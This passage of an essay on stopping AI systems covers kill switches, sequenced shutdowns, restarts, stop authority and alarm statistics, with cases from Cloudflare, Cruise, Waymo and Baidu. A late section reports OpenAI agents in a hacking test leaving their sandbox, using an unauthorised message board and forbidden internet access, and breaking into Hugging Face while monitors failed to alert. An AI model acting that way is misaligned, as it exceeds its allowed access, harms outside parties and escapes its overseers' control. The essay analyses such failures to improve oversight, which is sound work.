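During a Cloudflare outage in February 2026, some customers could fix the problem themselves and others couldn't. Some customers bring their own internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to the internet in blocks called prefixes. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that a new clean-up program was supposed to request a list of prefixes awaiting deletion. Because of a bug, it received a list of every prefix and started deleting them. It withdrew about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the total, and the services at those addresses became unreachable.

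At 19:19 UTC, Cloudflare told customers they could restore their addresses with a dashboard control, and many did. But for about 300 prefixes, the program had also deleted the settings this control needed. Cloudflare's engineers had to restore those themselves, and finished at 23:03. These customers were trying to turn something on, but a stop button has the same weakness if a fault at the vendor can delete the settings it relies on.

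Cloudflare had full control of the program but still took 50 minutes to stop it after it started deleting at 17:56. Engineers were called in at 18:13, declared an incident at 18:18, and paged the responsible team at 18:21. An engineer shut the program down at 18:46. The refund agent would have overpaid $60,000 in those 50 minutes.

### Tickets inside the company

A deployer that can stop an AI system without the vendor may still have to wait for an internal ticket. Many large companies require approval for any change to a live system, and closing the gateway or cancelling a key may count as a change. The rule is useful because hasty changes cause many outages, and at Knight Capital an attempted repair made things worse.

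Requiring approval for an emergency stop, though, can cost more than it saves. Suppose approval takes 20 minutes and delaying a refund costs the retailer $2, as before. Stopping all refunds for those 20 minutes costs $4,800. Waiting for approval costs nothing if the alarm is false and $24,000 if the fault is real, so stopping at once is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real fault is above 20%.

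The retailer can approve the stop in advance, as a standing change with a fixed procedure, and review each use afterwards. Restarts and repairs should still need the usual approval. The switch must also not depend on the approval system. After the November outage, Cloudflare began revising its "break glass" procedures, which let staff bypass normal restrictions in an emergency. One aim was to remove circular dependencies, where the tool for fixing a system needs that same system to work. On 1 May, six weeks before the dashboard trouble in June, Cloudflare (2026) announced that the wider programme was complete.

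### What only the vendor can do

A deployer's switch can stop only that deployer's use of a model. If the model itself is dangerous, some deployers won't notice, others will be slow to act, and criminal customers won't want to stop using it. Only the vendor can withdraw a hosted model from everyone.

US lawmakers are trying to make sure vendors have this ability. According to Gartner's *First Take*, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require major AI developers to maintain shutdown capabilities and give the federal government emergency powers. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two later proposals. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute develop standards for controlling agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act, introduced on 24 September, is another kill-switch bill. These bills address dangers that a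 retailer's gateway can't, but the retailer would still need its gateway because a federal agency wouldn't shut down a model over a problem as small as $50 refunds.

Vendors can also see patterns that no single customer can. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 10,000. A customer with 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing one, while a vendor with ten million will have about 1,000 to study. But the vendor has to know what to look for. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, its tests looked good and trial users liked the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable data.

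### AI inside purchased software

AI built into other software is the hardest to stop without the vendor. In many such products, the software company runs the orchestrator, chooses the model and holds the access keys, so the customer has no gateway to close. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut the AI off.

Suppose the retailer buys help-desk software with an AI feature that answers complaints and pays small refunds. The software may have a setting that turns the feature off, but that setting is on the vendor's control panel. Without relying on the vendor, the retailer can revoke the software's access to its order records and payment account. This stops the AI from paying refunds, but it also stops human staff from looking up orders in the software. If the vendor supports a separate credential for the AI feature, the retailer can revoke only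 that credential and avoid this problem.

Some features use no credential that the retailer can revoke. If the software gives customers store credit and keeps the balances itself, the retailer can't stop it from issuing more. But customers have to spend the credit at the retailer's checkout, where the retailer can refuse any issued after the fault began. If the feature only chats with customers, the retailer can remove the chat window from its website. Both measures work because the AI's output has to pass through something the retailer controls.

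Sometimes the customer has no way to turn off an AI feature without the vendor. For example, the feature might write summaries in a personnel system, where managers act on them. The customer can then only tell its staff to ignore the summaries or stop using the whole system. Before buying such a product, the customer should work out how much harm it could do if the vendor took a day to respond. If that harm would be unacceptable, the customer shouldn't buy the product, or should at least keep the feature away from important decisions.

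A company also has to know which of its products contain agents. In IT Brew's article, an executive at the security company DigiCert recommends listing all the agents and dividing them into small groups, each with its own identity on the cloud platform. The company can then revoke one group's access through the platform's existing controls. This stop is narrower but still relies on the platform's control panel.

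### Which stops each party should hold

The stops belong with different parties because each can reach something that the others can't.

| Party | What it must be able to stop |
|---|---|
| Deployer | Everything its AI systems do with its own money, data and accounts |
| Vendor of the model | A model or version for all customers, and any one customer's access |
| Seller of software with AI in it | The AI feature for one customer, with the rest of the product still working |
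| Payment company or other outside service | Every request made with a particular key |

The deployer's stop has to work without the other three as far as possible. For payments, it can't be wholly independent of the payment company, because that company cancels the key. The retailer can cover this gap by closing the gateway, even if the payment company doesn't respond.

This leads to several technical arrangements:

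- The gateway and the key store run on machines that the AI vendor doesn't control.
- The retailer opens the payment account in its own name, and gives the vendor a separate key that it can cancel.
- Staff can reach the off-switch without the vendor's login. They also have a second way in, with a credential issued in advance, in case the usual login service is down.
- The gateway's permission to pay is a short lease.
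- The alarm for wrong refunds uses the retailer's own records, not the vendor's status page.

A thief could use the spare credential to shut down refunds, so the retailer should lock it away, limit it to the stop command and raise an alarm whenever someone uses it.

Contract terms can cover what the retailer can't do for itself:

- The vendor suspends the retailer's access within a fixed time after a named person asks, at any hour. This is a promise to act, where an ordinary support plan promises only to respond.
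- The retailer may stop using the system at any moment without a penalty.
- The vendor announces changes to the model beforehand and keeps the previous version available for a set period.
- Every AI feature in purchased software has its own off setting and its own credential.
- The vendor gives as much warning as the law allows before it withdraws a model, and lets the retailer export its data.

A small retailer may be unable to negotiate these terms, and a vendor that breaks them may owe only a credit, so the stop should never depend on the contract.

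### If the vendor goes dark

The retailer also needs a plan to keep refunds running when the vendor disappears. Gartner is mainly concerned with this problem and recommends a "don't-trust-the-vendor" design, in which a company's software calls models through a local proxy that can redirect requests to another vendor or to an open model on the company's own servers. Gartner sells this kind of advice and gives no figures for its claim that disruptions are highly probable. But the Fable 5 withdrawal lasted almost three weeks, which is long enough to justify some preparation.

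For a short outage, the retailer can let refunds wait. At the normal volume of 120 refunds a minute and $2 for each delayed refund, an hour costs $14,400. Paying every refund by hand isn't realistic at that volume, because if each takes two minutes, the work would keep 240 people busy. For longer outages, ordinary software with fixed rules could pay the simple cases, such as an undelivered parcel with a known price, and staff could handle the most urgent of the rest.

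A second model can take over more of the work, but it may make different mistakes, so the retailer should start it on a small share of refunds and check them. The second model should also not depend on the same companies as the first, because even models from different vendors can fail together if the retailer reaches both through the same cloud host. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) includes advice to divide applications so that one provider's outage doesn't spread, and to keep watching for dependence on a single vendor.

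The off-switch must also stop the fallback model. If the staff stop the agent by blocking the vendor's address, the orchestrator may treat this as an outage and switch to the second model. The orchestrator should check whether a stop is in force before it switches, and both models' payments should go through the same gateway.

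## Safe halts and restarts

Once the gateway has closed, neither the agent nor its fallback model can pay anyone. This ends the overpayments, but the halt may leave other problems. One customer may have received money that the retailer's books don't show, and another may be waiting for a refund that the agent had just promised. "Off" is a safe state for an agent that drafts internal reports, meaning that the halted system does no further harm. But people can be harmed when a car in traffic or an ambulance dispatch service stops doing its job, so "off" is not a safe state for those systems.

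A safe state also has to last as long as the stop does. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo driverless taxis got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that some stood still until their batteries ran out. A car with a flat battery can't move aside even when the road clears. Similarly, holding refunds for an hour does little harm, but after two weeks some customers will have asked their banks to reverse the original charge, and the retailer could then pay them twice.

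### Shutting down in sequence

Perez uses the process plant as his model of a sequenced shutdown, in which the order of the steps matters. A tank might hold two liquids that react and give off heat. One pump feeds in more liquid, another circulates cooling water, and a stirrer keeps the mixture even. If an operator cuts all the power, the feed stops, but so do the cooling and the stirring. The liquid already in the tank keeps reacting and gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction. Pressure builds until a relief valve opens or the tank bursts, so the halt causes the release the operator wanted to prevent.

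In a sequenced shutdown of a chemical reactor, the operator closes the feed at once but leaves the cooling and stirring on until the reaction has died down. Nuclear reactors also need cooling after they shut down. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept giving off heat, and three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

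The first step of a sequenced shutdown can be as fast as pulling the plug, but some equipment stays on. In the refund system, the permission to pay corresponds to the feed, and the retailer should revoke that permission immediately. The programs that record payments and keep logs are more like the cooling, and should keep running until the records are in order.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath.

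The most detailed account is a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical appendix by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit the pedestrian and began moving again at 1.83 seconds. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, and came to rest 8.8 seconds after impact.

The second movement was a safety function. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of active traffic after some collisions and to stay where they were after others. Just before the impact, the sensors used by the collision software could detect little of the pedestrian except a raised leg. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in the car's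 map.

The car stopped the second time because the trapped pedestrian's resistance had made its wheels turn unevenly, which the software treated as a malfunction. The software never identified a person under the car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the pullover might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Engineers call the condition the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term overstates how safe the condition is, since it means only a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. The car was already pulling over when Cruise's remote staff connected to it, within five seconds of the impact, and he argues that it should have waited for them. He suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. He also warns readers to assume that the commissioned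 report favours Cruise, although the company had little to gain from inventing such a damaging timeline.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 driverless systems and promised a software update that would have kept the car where it was. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025) that repeats this claim and attributes it to Cruise. By then Cruise had ceased operations.

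An orderly halt needs correct information about the situation, but wrong information may be what caused the emergency. Cruise's pullover was dangerous because it relied on a mistaken account of the collision. Letting the refund agent clean up before it stops carries the same risk if its records of what it has paid are wrong.

### Fleets that stopped in the road

Stopping in place can also be dangerous. At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began to receive reports that driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service had stopped in the road. More than 100 had halted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. Police reported no injuries. The Standard's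 *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some people were stuck for nearly two hours.

The police gave no cause beyond a system failure. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, attributes the stall to lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. It also reports several rear-end collisions. Neither Baidu nor the police seem to have confirmed its explanation of the stall. If it is right, the cars failed closed, as a refund server does when its lease lapses. Halting on lost contact is safe for a payment, but a car must first be able to get out of traffic on its own. The article describes a draft national standard that would require this ability when communications or remote help fail.

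A power cut on a Saturday in December 2025 darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarizes a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer and an ambulance held up for 40 minutes.

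Waymo then suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a research centre for technology law, some of the stranded cars were blocking one another. Clearing them could therefore mean releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if the control system treats each car as independent.

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but the cars in Wuhan needed to get off the road, so a deployer can't pick one resting position in advance that is safe everywhere.

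### A refund interrupted halfway

Software can also stop in a dangerous position, although nobody sees it standing in the road. Say a customer is owed $40 for a broken lamp, and the faulty update makes the agent ask for $90. The refund goes through these steps:

1. The orchestrator saves a note that the refund is pending.
2. It sends the request to the payment company.
3. The payment company accepts the request and moves the money.
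4. The orchestrator receives the reply and marks the refund as paid.
5. It emails the customer.

At 14:05 the staff shut the orchestrator down between steps 3 and 4. The customer has received $90, but the retailer's records still list the refund as pending, as they would if the request had never been sent. If the orchestrator retries the refund after a restart, the customer will get $180 in total for a $40 lamp. If it treats every pending refund as paid, some customers will never get their money.

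The saved note is a checkpoint, a record of progress that a program can resume from. It shows which refunds need attention, but not what happened to them after step 1.

To make a retry safe, the orchestrator can create a unique identifier for the refund before the first attempt, save it with the checkpoint and send it with each request. The payment company keeps a list of the identifiers it has seen. If one arrives again, the company returns the original result without issuing a second refund. Programmers call such a request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

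Attaching an identifier to a refund request protects the retailer from paying twice only if the identifier is tied to the customer's claim rather than to each attempt. After a restart, the model might read the customer's message again and produce a new refund request. If that request had a new identifier, the payment company would treat it as a second refund. Payment services may also discard old identifiers after a set time, so a retry that would be safe after an hour may cause a second refund after a month.

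Before retrying the refund, the staff should look it up in the payment company's records. If the original request never arrived, even a safe retry would pay the faulty $90 for the first time. The shutdown has cancelled the ordinary payment key, so the staff need a second key that can read those records but can't make payments. The retailer should set up this key beforehand.

The lookup shows that the customer received $90. The staff enter the payment in the books and then either ask for $50 back or write off the $50. Asking for the money back is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. When a task has several completed steps, a program usually compensates for them in reverse order. If the agent had reserved a replacement lamp and then booked a courier, the program would cancel the courier and then release the lamp.

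Compensating actions can't always undo the original mistake. The courier may have left already, and an apology doesn't make a customer forget a false email. Compensating actions are still actions, so the faulty agent shouldn't carry them out during a stop. Ordinary software or a member of staff should do so, using identifiers that prevent the same correction from happening twice.

A stop can also leave a data migration half done. Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records to a new database and is stopped after 400,000. Programs that read the new database won't find the other 600,000 customers. The agent can avoid this by copying the records in batches of 10,000, each inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. It saves its checkpoint in the same transaction, so the checkpoint always matches the data. A stop then loses at most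 one batch, or 1% of the work. Other programs keep using the old database until the new one has all the records, including any changes customers made during the migration.

### Cut, finish or hand over

An instant stop prevents the most new harm but leaves more to clean up than an orderly one. The retailer can compare the two for each kind of action. Blocking a refund that hasn't been sent costs $2 for the delay. Sending it costs $10 on average, since one in five is $50 too high, so the stop should block it. Recording a refund that has already been sent costs almost nothing and may prevent a second payment, so the orchestrator should finish that step.

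Whether to stop immediately or finish the current action depends partly on how well the deployer has prepared. If sorting out a partly sent refund took $15 of staff time, finishing it at an average cost of $10 would be cheaper. With checkpoints and identifiers, a quick lookup may resolve it for $2. Software designed to handle interruptions can therefore stop immediately in cases where other software would have to finish first.

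This suggests a rule by type of action:

| Type of action | Examples | What the stop should do |
|---|---|---|
| It can wait, or needn't happen at all | A refund not yet sent, a draft email | Cut at once |
| Leaving it half done is worse than finishing it, and it takes seconds | Recording a paid refund, copying one batch of records | Finish the current step |
| People depend on its continuing | Driving a car, dispatching ambulances | Hand over to a person or a simpler system, then stop |

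Steps in the middle row need a deadline, or one stuck step could delay the stop indefinitely. The retailer might allow five seconds, then cut the step off and mark it for review. It should also let a step finish only if the fault can't have affected the software performing it. The bookkeeping program qualifies because it copies the payment company's reply and doesn't use the model. A step that may do irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of some records, should be cut off even if that leaves it half done.

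The gateway and the orchestrator should hold this classification, where the agent can't change it. Otherwise a malfunctioning agent could label all its work as unfinished and keep going. The deployer has to classify the actions before launch, because the person who presses the switch won't have time to do it.

Handing over is the hardest of the three to arrange. If the service has to continue, Lu requires a trusted replacement to take over before the agent stops. The faulty agent keeps running during the handover, so a service like ambulance dispatch should have the replacement on standby at all times. The replacement can be much simpler than the agent, such as a fixed rule that sends the nearest free ambulance.

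Waymo's backlog shows that people can take over only as much work as they have time for. The retailer's staff can't pay 120 refunds a minute by hand, so they should handle the urgent cases and let the rest wait.

### What a restart requires

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. None fully explains what to preserve after a stop or when operation may resume, so deployers will have to write most of the conditions themselves. For test environments, Lu asks for a checked configuration and a review of any saved state the system will reuse, but a live system needs more.

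Before changing anything, the retailer should copy the logs, the queue, the agent's notes, its instructions and the table of exchange rates, because a repair can destroy this evidence. It should also record which version of the model was running, since the vendor may withdraw that version. Koopman found no sign that Cruise had a methodical way to preserve evidence such as the car's configuration and communication logs, beyond downloading data from the car.

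Evidence is of little use if nobody knows it has arrived. The full video of the Cruise accident was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Quinn Emanuel found that the system did not notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all the other data. During the night, executives had been choosing excerpts from a shorter video that left out the dragging.

Then somebody has to find the cause and work out when it could do harm again. Cruise traced the pullover to its collision software. It also spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to learn whether and when the problem could recur. Its other driverless cars kept running in the meantime, and Koopman criticises the company for not taking them off the road. The chief executive had called the accident an extremely rare event. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its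 whole driverless fleet.

When the cause stays unknown, the retailer could still restart the system if a separate control would block the same harm, such as a check that compares each refund with the amount owed. The retailer would first have to test that control on the preserved faulty refunds.

A named person should approve the restart, preferably someone who didn't write the repair, since its author has a stake in it working. The approver should see the cause, the test results and a list of unresolved payments. The list matters because staff may have paid some customers by hand during the stop. Those customers' messages are still on hold, and the agent will pay them again unless someone removes the messages or gives both payments the same identifier.

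The agent should return to full speed gradually. After a two-hour stop, 14,400 messages are waiting. Running the agent at double speed to clear them would also double the losses, to $2,400 a minute, if the fault is still there. The retailer could begin with six refunds a minute and check each one before it goes out. Checking 20 takes less than four minutes, and if the fault still affected one in five at random, the chance that all 20 would be correct is about 1%. The agent can then go up to 30 a minute, and later to 120, before it starts on the backlog. The step at 30 a minute is meant to catch faults that appear only under load, like the overloaded database that delayed Google's recovery in Iowa.

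Cruise planned its own staged return, installing the update in cars with human supervisors before any driverless car could use it. Baidu's taxis reappeared in Wuhan in August 2026, about four months after the stall. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), which draws on users' posts, they returned to outlying districts first. Baidu had not published the cause of the stall or what it had repaired, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the service was ready to restart.

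### Why automatic restarts defeat a stop

The Cruise car restarted itself a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before anyone could have looked at the scene. A program that restarts a stopped agent, as the monitoring program did with the paused refund agent at 14:20, also takes away a person's chance to look at the situation before the agent resumes.

If the platform restarts an agent soon after a halt, most of the losses can continue. Suppose an automatic trigger halts the refund agent after 60 seconds of overpayments, and the platform restarts it 30 seconds later. Each 90-second cycle costs $1,200, so the agent loses $48,000 an hour, compared with $72,000 without a stop. Each cycle may also leave another batch of refunds half recorded.

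The retailer can still use automatic restarts to recover from ordinary crashes. It can store the stop order outside the agent, in a place that every copy must check before it starts work. A restarted agent then resumes unless it finds a stop order, in which case it stays off until the named person removes the order. It should also stay off if it can't check whether there is an order.

A lapsed lease falls between the two cases. If a server halts only because it lost contact for a minute, it can safely resume once the control service confirms that nobody has ordered a stop. Before resuming, it should look up any refund that the interruption left pending.

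## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

The retailer can take its time deciding who approves a restart, but someone has to order the stop within seconds. Suppose a night-shift clerk notices that a customer received $90 instead of $40. She can close the gateway with one command, but she may not know whether she is allowed to, or whether one wrong payment is reason enough.

Perez separates four questions that talk of a kill switch tends to merge:

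- What can the available controls stop, how quickly, and with what side effects? He calls these the technical affordances.
- Who may order which stop, under what conditions, and how can others contest it? This is interruption authority.
- What evidence justifies a stop? He calls this the epistemic trigger.
- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence? This is epistemic standing. The retailer has to decide whether the clerk's word is enough or an engineer must confirm it.

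Good answers to all four still don't guarantee a stop. Before dawn on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button, and nobody needed expertise to see the danger, but for most of the time he was trapped, nobody had the job of stopping the escalator. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later.

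### What has stopped harmful AI systems

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. His copy, from May 2026, listed 1,480 incidents since 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his questions, applied the questions to the other 1,400, and dropped 187 in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. These are the other 241:

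| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |

The 80% is not a failure rate for off-switches. Perez didn't count a withdrawal after the harm was complete, so the figure includes incidents with little left to stop, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Successful stops are also less likely to get into the database, since a stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news.

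Perez's findings on why nothing stopped these systems are more useful. In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, which Perez classified as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. He concludes that, for most harms, stopping AI is more a legal and institutional problem than a technical one.

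The pattern is reversed for agents. Of the 35 agentic systems in this group, 30 lacked the technology and five lacked the authority. But only six of those 30 were software agents, and most of the others were vehicles and robots, so the study offers little evidence about systems like the refund agent. Authority also means something different in the retailer's case. Perez often describes a court's or regulator's power over somebody else's system, whereas the retailer already has the right to stop its own agent and may lack only an employee who knows that she is allowed to do it.

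Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of classification. Each answered the same fixed questions about every incident without seeing the other's answers. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. For feasibility, Perez reports a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.32. This implies that the models would have agreed about 41% of the time by chance.

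Perez settled the two models' disagreements by rules that he registered after seeing a preview of 200 incidents but before applying them to the whole set. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen because they were hard, and changed five, so two models can make the same mistake.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is the weakest result. Perez has no agreement figure for it, and it depends heavily on his convention of counting harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although he noted in his own instrument that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible. Another researcher could reasonably have counted many of these harms as technical gaps. The finding that institutions stop AI systems far more often than built-in cutoffs do is stronger, at least for incidents that get reported.

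### The alerts at OpenAI

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that evidence may not lead to a stop even when the company is able to make one. OpenAI's agents left the test environment during an internal test of their hacking skills. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
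|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled the July alert |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
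| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the test runs, and a day later they connected the activity to Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, after three of these four warnings. OpenAI's response on 5 July shows that it could shut down a service and revoke credentials within a day once somebody decided to. Most of the delay came from how people judged the evidence and whom they told.

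OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call staff's reasoning on 27 June. Signs of an attack are normal in a test that asks models to attack software, so the alert may have looked like the test working as intended. The team that had seen the message board in May could have interpreted the alert differently, but the leaders who handled the July response didn't grasp its significance either.

The agents left plenty of evidence to read. Perez reports that an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. Fortune (2026) notes that the monitoring OpenAI did have in place failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the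 security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that claim is about a later system and an incident OpenAI already understood.

A separate incident that month ended faster. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was evaluating an OpenAI model when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. OpenAI reports that the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detection. That hour excludes any time before detection, so it isn't the full stop latency.

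In August, OpenAI changed its stopping rule to require staff to pause activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. The technology site TechSpot adds that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the suspicious activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

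On 27 June, staff looked for a reason to stop and didn't find one. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to continue, but only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. Someone who thinks an alert is part of a test may not class it that way.

The retailer should copy this default but not the time limits. Taking thirty minutes to raise an alert and another thirty to judge it would cost $72,000 in wrong refunds. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

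### Why most alarms are false

Dismissing an alarm is dangerous, but if the retailer stopped the agent at every alarm, most of the stops would be unnecessary. Because faults are rare, even a good detector's alarms are usually false.

Suppose a monitoring program checks the refund agent once a minute. It raises an alarm in 99% of the minutes with a fault, which is its sensitivity, and in 1% of the minutes without one. A fault is present in one minute in 10,000. Over a million minutes:

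- 100 minutes have a fault, and the program raises an alarm in 99 of them.
- 999,900 minutes have no fault, and the program raises an alarm in 9,999 of them.

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real. Any one alarm therefore has about a 1% chance of being real, although the program classifies 99% of all minutes correctly.

This detector would raise about 14 false alarms a day, while a minute with a fault occurs about once a week. If the staff stopped all refunds for 20 minutes after each alarm, the agent would run for 100 minutes on average between stops. It would be idle for four hours a day, which would cost $57,600 at $2 for each delayed refund.

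Making the detector more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught every fault, only 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting false alarms from one minute in 100 to one in 10,000 would raise that share to about 50%. A vendor that advertises only the share of faults its monitor catches therefore omits the more important number, the false alarm rate. Dhodapkar and Pishori, whom Perez cites, built a monitor that detected 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead. That warning time is useful, but a company can't decide whether to let such a monitor stop its agents until it knows how often the monitor would stop a healthy one.

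### Matching the stop to the evidence

A weak alarm can justify a brief hold on refunds even when it can't justify a longer one. As with widening a stop, holding refunds is cheaper than letting them through when the chance of a real fault is above *c* ÷ *h*, where *c* is the cost of holding one refund and *h* is the average harm per refund if the fault is real. For stopping all refunds until a person has investigated, the threshold is $2 ÷ $10, or 20%, far above the 1% chance of a real fault after a single alarm. But if the retailer held its refunds for only a minute and then released them automatically, hardly any customer would notice, so the cost might be one cent per refund. The threshold would then be 0.1%, which a single alarm easily passes.

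Weak evidence should therefore trigger small, reversible stops. A stop is small if it affects few actions or lasts a short time, and reversible if the harm it does ends when somebody lifts it. Both properties lower *c* and therefore the amount of evidence needed.

The hold also gives the retailer time to get better evidence. Suppose an agent without the fault gets one refund in 1,000 wrong. While the refunds wait, ordinary software compares 20 of them, chosen at random, with the amounts owed. The chance of finding at least one error is about 99% if the fault is real and about 2% if it isn't. An error in the sample therefore raises the probability of a fault from 1% to about 33%, which is enough to stop all refunds. If all 20 are correct, the probability falls to about one in 8,600, and the refunds can go out.

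With this second test, the retailer would still stop all refunds by mistake about twice a week, or roughly twice for every real stop. At 20 minutes each, these mistaken stops would cost about $9,600 a week, compared with over $400,000 for stopping at every alarm.

The second test has to be independent of the first. If both compare refunds with the same price list, an error in the list will trip both, and the second result adds nothing. For the same reason, a second alarm in a row from one detector may add little evidence. If false alarms were unrelated from minute to minute and real faults persisted, a second alarm would raise the probability of a real fault to about 50%. It would raise it less if a single cause, such as a holiday sale, could trigger false alarms every minute for a whole day.

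The rule doesn't always favour small stops. If the agent is about to send a million dollars to an unfamiliar account, a 1% chance that the payment is wrong is an expected loss of $10,000. That alone justifies blocking the payment until someone has checked it, even if the delay is expensive. But pausing an ambulance dispatcher for even one minute would need strong evidence.

### Software, staff and the fear of being wrong

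The retailer's limit is 25 seconds, so software has to place the first hold. People would also do this job badly. Perez summarises research showing that vigilance decays when a person watches a process that rarely needs intervention, and that overseers tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Green, whom he cites, studied 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded that they rely on checks that people can't perform. A clerk who gets 14 false alarms a day will soon stop reading them, as Knight Capital's staff did with their e-mails. If software does the 20-refund check first, she gets about three alarms a week, one of them real.

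Automatic pauses already exist on a small scale. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running agents that looks at a whole session, not just single actions. It can pause the session and ask the user to review what happened. The pause affects only that session, and the user can resume it if the alarm was false.

A vendor's alert can also serve as a trigger, but it is weak evidence. In its developer documentation, OpenAI tells companies to treat such an alert as a concern to investigate. It also warns that an alert marked as having paused a request doesn't confirm that execution stopped, and advises companies to check their own records. The retailer could let a vendor's alert trigger the one-minute hold, then do its own check before deciding on a full stop.

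People are still necessary for faults that the software wasn't built to notice. The clerk who saw the $90 refund has found one, though her evidence is weaker than it looks. If one refund in 1,000 is wrong on an ordinary day, the agent makes about 173 mistakes a day, and somebody is bound to come across one. She shouldn't have to settle this before acting. The retailer can authorise her in advance to order the short hold on her own judgement, which also starts the check. These permissions might look like this:

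| Evidence | Stop | Who may order it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, or one worried employee | Hold refunds for a minute | The monitoring software or anyone on duty | Automatically, if the check finds nothing |
| An error in the random check | Stop all refunds | The monitoring software or anyone on duty | A named person lifts it |
| Wrong refunds in one currency, correct ones in the rest | Keep only that currency stopped | The manager on duty | A named person lifts it after a repair |

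Anyone on duty can widen a stop, but only a manager can narrow one, because narrowing it by mistake allows incorrect refunds to go out. The switch should also verify who is giving the order, since otherwise a stranger could shut the business down.

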